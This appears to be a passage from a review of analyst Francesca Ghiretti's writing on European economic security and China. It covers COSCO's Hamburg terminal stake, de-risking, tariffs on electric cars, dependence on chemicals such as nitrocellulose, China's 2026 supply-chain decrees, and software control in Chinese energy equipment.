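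They accept that reducing dependence is useful, but give three reasons why it cannot be enough. Reducing dependence takes years, while coercion can stop a factory within weeks. China is working to keep Europe dependent. Governments also cannot foresee every weak point. For example, few people had worried about Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, before the closure of one packaging plant in China disrupted carmakers around the world.

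The CSIS report on the eight cases recommended a strategy based on denial. That advice made sense in 2023, when Chinese coercion usually meant losing sales of goods like wine or salmon, which exporters could try to sell elsewhere. A carmaker without magnets has fewer options, which strengthens ECFR's case for being able to retaliate.

ECFR wants the EU to adopt a doctrine of "escalate to negotiate", with clear red lines and believable consequences for crossing them. In the RAND paper, China deters others without any formal doctrine, but Europe has more need to settle its response in advance. China's leaders can act quickly and alone, whereas EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, and member states largely decide their own export controls on dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses). The EU does have one faster route, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it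 restrict trade and investment in response to coercion. The instrument was only a proposal when Ghiretti described it in February 2023.

A written doctrine would not settle who bears the cost of economic measures against China. A ban on selling it certain machines would hurt the few places that make them, while import restrictions would spread the cost more evenly but take longer to hurt China. Gehrke and Schmelzer leave these trade-offs to governments. Until governments settle them, Beijing has good reason to doubt a European threat, even if Brussels has a carefully written doctrine.

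### The Dutch reports

The Chinese practice hardest for Europe to copy would be preparing the public for economic pain. *Nederland voorbereid* ("Netherlands prepared"), a report for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, deals with the related problem of how a democracy can get ready for war (Kreetz, Huismans and colleagues, 2025). It draws on a literature review, stakeholder interviews, an expert workshop and studies of the UK, Sweden and Ukraine. Ghiretti is the last of five named authors, so the report is a weaker guide to her own views than the deterrence paper.

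The team defines a war economy as one in which the government systematically intervenes to strengthen society and the armed forces "during conflict". But two of its five phases, building resilience and preparing for war, come before any fighting. The phases are more useful than the definition because much of the advice is about what to do in peacetime.

RAND's *Lessons from war economies for a resilient Dutch society* recommends that the government strengthen social cohesion and the national will to fight, borrowing from Scandinavian plans that give civilians a part in defence. It also recommends mapping supply chains now, because companies usually know their main suppliers but not the firms further down the chain, where a raw material shortage may begin. Finally, it calls for clarifying which emergency laws apply when, coordinating with the EU and involving companies well beyond the defence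 industry.

Ghiretti's other Dutch-language report from 2025, on greenfield investments, returns to investment screening. RSM notes that the Dutch screening law, in force since June 2023, mainly covers acquisitions. The law may therefore not let officials examine a new foreign-owned factory, even if the country comes to depend on what it makes.

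## Commentary on trade, technology and European leverage

Ghiretti wrote most of her commentary in response to events, so it shows how her views changed over time. Her column for *Internationale Politik Quarterly* (IPQ) is called Geoeconomic Front Lines. Besides her own podcast, she hosted two episodes of a MERICS series on de-risking in July 2023 and interviewed specialists on American and Japanese policy. She was the guest on the final episode, *The EU and de-risking, with Francesca Ghiretti*.

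Journalists also draw on Ghiretti's work. On 4 December 2022, the shipping magazine *The Maritime Executive* quoted her on COSCO in "Growing Concern About COSCO's Rising European Footprint". The magazine took the quotation from an article she and a co-author had published the previous week, but credited only her.

### A Chinese stake in Hamburg

That article was *COSCO’s Hamburg Terminal Acquisition* (Ghiretti and Gunter, 2022). COSCO wanted 35% of Tollerort, the smallest of Hamburg's four container terminals. Germany's economy minister indicated that the government would probably veto the deal. HHLA, the port operator, replied that the deal would bring investment and posed no threat to national security (Wilkes and Delfs, *Hamburg Port Backs COSCO Terminal Acquisition Over German Government’s China Concerns*, 2022). After months of argument, the government offered COSCO 24.9%.

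Ghiretti and Gunter agreed that the purchase posed no immediate danger. They worried more about the Chinese state's overall position, since COSCO and another state company already had shares in 15 European ports. COSCO could accept low profits to win customers because it had subsidies and cheap state loans. Its subsidiaries could also carry cargo between ports within a European country, while China kept foreign companies out of its own domestic shipping.

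They compared this to petrol stations. If European owners in China are allowed to sell only petrol, while Chinese owners in Europe can also sell snacks, the Chinese owners can cut their petrol prices and make up the loss on snacks. The comparison explains how COSCO could undercut its rivals, but the article gives no example of it doing so in a European port.

Ghiretti and Gunter's point about bargaining is better supported. Some German officials feared that COSCO would send its ships to Rotterdam or Antwerp if Berlin refused. Each government therefore has a reason to accept a deal that all of them together might reject. Ghiretti and Gunter wanted the EU to have more say in screening, and reviews to consider dependence that builds slowly as well as immediate threats. The EU's new screening regulation still leaves the final decision to national governments.

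Clark's *EU Outrage Clouds Hamburg Port Deal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggested that the approval might be smarter than it looked. Ghiretti and Gunter did not want to keep COSCO out of Europe either. They proposed applying competition law to Chinese state companies and writing common EU rules on domestic shipping, which could limit COSCO's advantages without banning its investments.

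### The dispute over de-risking

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, introduced de-risking as an EU policy in March 2023. That December, Ghiretti joined a debate about it in ChinaFile, *What Does It Really Mean for Europe to ‘De-Risk’* (Stec and König, 2023). She thought the term's vagueness had helped it spread but also let governments interpret it as they liked. Von der Leyen had meant it to cover diplomacy too, but it had come to describe only economic policy.

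Ghiretti expected more trouble from putting the policy into practice. Member states already struggled to run investment screening and export controls efficiently. They had uneven access to data on their dependencies and no agreed way to assess them, so two countries could study the same supply chain and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

Others doubted the policy itself. The economist Alicia García Herrero pointed out that no other supplier had the capacity to replace China's solar panels, batteries and wind turbines quickly, and that the EU lacked the money to subsidise new industries as the United States had. EuroHub4Sino, a European network for research on China, asked in a 2024 policy paper whether the risk justified the expense when governments could spend the money on something else.

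Ghiretti's later work partly answers the question of cost. In her 2026 column on chemicals, she wants the EU to separate real security risks from "merely economic inconveniences", which would limit the expense to fewer products. But she does not estimate what even this narrow policy would cost. In *Diversification Isn't Enough to Cure Europe's Economic Dependence on China*, she and Hanns Maull also warn that finding new suppliers is no panacea.

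Another objection is that talk of risk damages trust. Thomas König, whose organisation works on German business with China, said that senior Chinese contacts had called de-risking "just window-dressing for de-coupling". In a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, the author agrees with Hang Yuan of Sichuan University that the term is a "discourse trap" that stigmatises China and gives the EU a moral excuse for trade barriers. Ghiretti has not answered this charge directly, but she advises the EU to choose achievable aims and not to try to change China's economic system.

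### Tariffs on Chinese electric cars

In June 2024 the European Commission announced duties on Chinese electric cars, a month after the United States had raised its own to 100%. Ghiretti argued in "Not All Tariffs Are the Same" that the two measures had different purposes. The United States was competing with China, while the EU wanted to offset Chinese subsidies so that European carmakers could compete on fair terms.

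The EU proposed duties of 17.4% on BYD, 20% on Geely and 38.1% on the state-owned SAIC, on top of its existing 10% tariff on imported cars. Ghiretti noted that even the highest rate would not shield European carmakers from Chinese competition. The EU had more at stake than the US, since about 37% of its imported electric cars came from China, compared with about 2% of America's.

To test the EU's motives, she asked whether it would still have imposed the duties if Chinese cars had won the same market share without subsidies. She thought not, though she admitted that this scenario was hard to imagine and that worry about Europe's car industry had prompted the investigation.

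Zhang (2024), in *EU and US do not want the same thing*, reached a similar view on the same day but saw "a strong protectionist undertone". Writing for ICAS, a think tank on US–China relations, Zhang observed that BYD faced a lower duty than SAIC despite being the stronger competitor. A purely protectionist tariff would have hit BYD hardest. The gap may have had another cause, because SAIC's 38.1% was also the rate for companies that had not cooperated with the investigation. Still, basing the duties on subsidies limits how far the EU can protect its carmakers, whatever its reasons for investigating.

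Some Americans wanted the EU to abandon that limit. An April opinion article in Roll Call (2025), a Washington newspaper, put the final EU duties at 17% to 35% and urged Brussels to match the American rate so that Beijing could not exploit the difference. It argued that both markets should then open to Chinese companies willing to build factories there.

Ghiretti hoped for a negotiated settlement but saw two obstacles. The EU would need a way to make sure China kept to the agreement, and it had not said what it wanted. It could ask Beijing, for example, to suspend the subsidies or raise Chinese carmakers' costs. Two years later, the lack of a clear aim became the main theme of her writing on trade.

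### From economic security to economic statecraft

In 2024 Ghiretti attributed the EU's tariffs to its respect for rules. By September 2025 she thought the EU relied on those rules too heavily. In *The Return of Economic Statecraft* (Ghiretti, 2025), she argued that Europeans had preferred to talk about economic security because it fitted their legal habits. WTO rules allow exceptions for national security, so the EU could screen investments and control exports without giving up its role as a defender of the trading system.

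She thought this approach could not cope with governments that openly used trade as a source of power. Donald Trump had imposed tariffs unilaterally, and his second administration treated export controls more as bargaining chips than as security measures. China had used its market for political ends for years. The EU had not yet used its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

Ghiretti proposed that the EU practise economic statecraft itself, acting early and sometimes alone. She also wanted member states to give Brussels more powers, because no single country could match China or the United States. National governments have been reluctant to do this, for example on investment screening. Ghiretti said the EU need not copy either power or abandon rules, but she did not specify which WTO rules it should be willing to break.

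In an earlier IPQ column, Ghiretti also recommended closer cooperation with the members of the CPTPP, a trade agreement that includes Japan, Canada and Australia.

### Chemicals

Most European work on supply chains has dealt with minerals and green technology. In her 26 March column, *Chemicals*, Ghiretti (2026) argued that chemicals deserve the same attention because so many industries need them. A shortage of phosphates, for instance, would hurt fertiliser makers first, then farmers and food companies.

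She reported that China accounted for 46% of global chemical sales in 2025 and Europe for 13%. European companies closed plants with a capacity of more than 11 million tonnes in 2023 and 2024. Those figures show how far European industry has shrunk, but they don't measure Europe's dependence on China. Her best example of that dependence is nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of artillery propellant.

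Europe needs about 20,000 tonnes of nitrocellulose a year for propellant and probably makes between 4,500 and 10,000. Manufacturers make it from cotton linters, short fibres left over from cotton processing, and the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall said in 2024 that Europe got more than 70% of its linters from China. Building more nitrocellulose plants would leave shell production exposed to a Chinese cutoff unless manufacturers also found other fibres. Rheinmetall has bought a German producer, and companies in France and Poland are also adding capacity.

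Besides China, high costs in Europe are part of the problem. Gas costs two to three times as much in the EU as in the United States, and ethylene, the basis of many plastics, cost 3.2 times as much to make in Europe in 2024. The German company BASF has closed plants at Ludwigshafen while building a complex in southern China budgeted at about €10 billion. Ghiretti thinks this makes commercial sense for BASF, which expects most of the industry's growth to be in Asia, but it also ties the company's European customers more closely to China.

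Ghiretti wants cheaper low-carbon electricity and a list of the chemicals that matter most for security. She would also extend the EU's target of keeping dependence on any one country below 65% from raw materials to processed chemicals. Tariffs on Chinese chemicals would not lower European gas prices, which is one reason it matters what the EU expects its trade measures to achieve.

### De-risking or rebalancing

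By June 2026 EU leaders were discussing much tougher trade measures against China. In "Countering China Is No Longer Optional", Ghiretti supported action but thought the leaders had not decided what it was meant to achieve.

An EU tariff on Chinese batteries could serve either de-risking or rebalancing. For de-risking, it should protect European battery plants until they can supply the continent in a crisis. The EU can accept higher prices, and it does not have to "win" the dispute, only to hold out long enough to build that capacity. Ghiretti warns that three years of protection would be worthless if governments spent them deliberating. For rebalancing, the tariff should offset subsidies and restore fair prices, and Europe could then go on buying most of its batteries from China.

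Ghiretti prefers de-risking before rebalancing, though she accepts that governments may have to rebalance first if industries are about to collapse. De-risking first would make Europe better able to withstand retaliation, but it would take years, and cheap imports could drive more factories out of business in the meantime. Rebalancing first could help those factories sooner but might start a fight that Europe is not ready for.

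She applied this distinction to a proposed European version of Section 301, the American law that lets Washington impose tariffs over trade practices it considers unfair. Under existing procedures, the EU often has to prove that imports have injured a particular industry. The new instrument would let the EU act against wider distortions in sectors such as chemicals, machinery and semiconductors, and keep trade barriers in place for as long as the imbalance lasted.

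That suits rebalancing because China's subsidies affect many industries at once, but it could make de-risking harder. Brussels might want to offer lower tariffs in return for reliable export licences for rare earths, but could not easily do so if the tariffs had to stay until China's growth model changed. Beijing might then retaliate before Europe had time to prepare. The EU could avoid some of this by writing the law so that it can suspend tariffs as part of a deal. Ghiretti says the EU should design the instrument differently if it wants room for de-risking.

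### China's April decrees and the Nuctech case

De-risking had also become harder in April 2026, when China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two decrees. One made supply chains a matter of national security and let officials intervene in company decisions, including decisions to move away from Chinese suppliers. The other let Beijing forbid organisations in China to comply with foreign sanctions and export controls that it considered unjustified.

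Ghiretti divides de-risking into three steps and argues that the decrees, which she describes as "locking the exits", obstruct all of them. A European carmaker might begin by asking its Chinese magnet supplier where the metals come from, which officials could treat as an unauthorised investigation. If it then stopped dealing with a company under European sanctions, it could face penalties in China for complying with those sanctions. If it finally moved its orders to another country, Beijing could call this a threat to national security.

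Her main evidence that Beijing will use these powers is the case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In mid-May China told organisations under its jurisdiction not to cooperate with an EU anti-subsidy investigation into the company. The EU follows WTO rules partly by gathering evidence before it acts, so such an order could weaken even its most cautious measures.

But Nuctech involved European officials investigating subsidies, which is part of rebalancing. It does not show that China will punish a private company for mapping its suppliers or moving its orders. The threat may still deter companies without any prosecutions, if their lawyers advise against asking the questions. The electric-car investigation also suggests that obstruction harms China, because companies that cooperated were due to pay duties of 21% and the others 38.1%.

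Ghiretti concludes that Europe might have to use trade barriers to get China to negotiate and to win room to de-risk. This would be difficult because Beijing would be giving up the European dependence that makes its threats effective. Success against China also wouldn't fix Europe's other weaknesses. She points out that four of the world's ten most innovative countries are in the EU, but their companies still lack a European market integrated enough to grow in.

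### Europe's leverage

On 1 October 2026, before the EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič travelled to China, Ghiretti and other specialists discussed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Taking the Pulse* whether the EU could hold its own against China. She thought it could. The EU had a market that China needed and the legal tools to restrict access to it, but Beijing had not believed that member states would use them together. That had begun to change as more governments came to see Chinese competition as a threat to Europe's economic survival. She wanted all 27 member states to share the costs, so that a few did not bear most of the retaliation.

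Noah Gordon of ECFR was more pessimistic about supplies. He expected China to dominate rare earths through 2030, which makes it hard to postpone a trade dispute until Europe has de-risked. He wanted the EU to "play offense" by showing that it could withhold goods such as aircraft parts and chipmaking machinery. Noah Barkin of the research firm Rhodium Group also favoured firmer action but advised Brussels to proceed "without fanfare" to avoid appearing to escalate. Both approaches could support Ghiretti's case for credibility. Gordon's would make Europe's resolve more visible to Beijing, while Barkin's might make it easier to keep 27 governments united.

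Zsuzsa Anna Ferenczy of the Wilfried Martens Centre put China's annual surplus in goods trade with the EU at roughly €360 billion. She thought the European market gave the EU leverage only if its governments could act together and accept some economic pain. Ghiretti held a similar view, though Ferenczy put more weight on Europe's own problems, including high energy costs and weak investment.

By July, Germany had already joined France in calling for stronger EU defences, Xu reported in *France, Germany put up united front against China's economic 'challenges'* (2026). On 5 October, French president Emmanuel Macron and German chancellor Friedrich Merz wrote to von der Leyen to propose a rapid-action trade measure. They saw an urgent need to deal with imports of chemicals, hybrid cars and PET, a common plastic, according to The Straits Times' *France, Germany push for EU rapid-response trade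 tool* (2026).

The letter also called for an instrument to make Europe reduce its dependencies, according to Global Times' *FM urges EU to work with China in same direction on trade* (2026). Paris and Berlin were thus pursuing both goals that Ghiretti had told leaders to separate, though with a different instrument for each. China's foreign ministry called for dialogue, and its commerce ministry urged France and Germany to "uphold openness, cooperation and free trade", according to CNA's *China warns France, Germany against 'protectionist' trade tools* (2026).

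In her 13 October column *EU China Policy Finally Gets a Franco-German Steering*, Ghiretti (2026) welcomed a Franco-German "non-paper", an informal policy document, on trade with China. She argued that it gave the Commission the support it had needed in its talks with Beijing. She expected the following months to show whether the direction of trade was really changing.

The early signs were mixed. The day before her column appeared, Euronews' *EU’s China trade breakthrough risks taking pressure off Beijing* (2026) reported fears that a new trade deal would lead the EU to ease pressure on Beijing. In November, members of the European Parliament called for a strategy that went beyond piecemeal deals, according to Euronews' *MEPs demand tougher EU trade strategy to counter China* (2026).

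Lubin (2026) wrote in *China and its trading partners are moving towards an economic peace* that Beijing appeared to have embraced stability with the EU and the United States, although disputes over its currency and export model remained. In June, Ghiretti had expected Chinese pressure to increase. A calmer autumn does not prove her wrong, since a truce could also give Europe time to de-risk, as she wants it to.

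### Connected energy systems, chips and AI

Ghiretti's most detailed article on technology, written with Conlan Ellis for The Wire China in 2025 or later, is about the software in energy equipment. An electric-car battery needs a management system, made up of sensors and programs that control charging speed and cooling. Chinese companies such as CATL and BYD often supply this software with the battery, so a buyer can remain dependent on them for years after delivery.

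Ghiretti and Ellis worry that a Chinese company could switch off a power system, and that in a political dispute it might delay updates or restrict technical support. Even uncertainty about this could make projects harder to finance. They also point to data stored abroad and to flaws that buyers cannot find because the code is secret. In one American incident, a cyberattack left operators unable to monitor about 500 megawatts of wind and solar power. Ghiretti and Ellis do not cite a case in which a Chinese battery maker used its software as leverage.

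The Internet Governance Project (2024), an academic research group, found no serious national security risk from cyber events involving Chinese battery storage. This finding challenges the concern about hacking but not the one about withheld updates, which would need no cyberattack. The EU's security think tank, EUISS, goes further than Ghiretti and Ellis by calling for a "Made in Europe" requirement for critical infrastructure because of cyber threats from Chinese solar inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid.

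Ghiretti and Ellis would still allow purchases of Chinese technology, but under stricter conditions. They want governments to require verified security, settle who controls updates and emergency overrides, and keep critical equipment off the network if its supplier refuses these terms. The conditions would apply to suppliers from any country. They would protect better against secret or remote interference than against a supplier that stopped providing updates. In that case, buyers could cope only if someone else could maintain the software.

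The article mentions AI briefly, as a tool for predicting battery faults and improving production. Ghiretti's comments on chips are also brief. In March 2026 she warned that China controlled important chemicals for making them, and in June she listed semiconductors among the industries that a European Section 301 could cover. CSIS lists only her work on tariffs, although she used to be a fellow at its AI centre, and neither CSIS nor RAND lists anything by her on AI safety.
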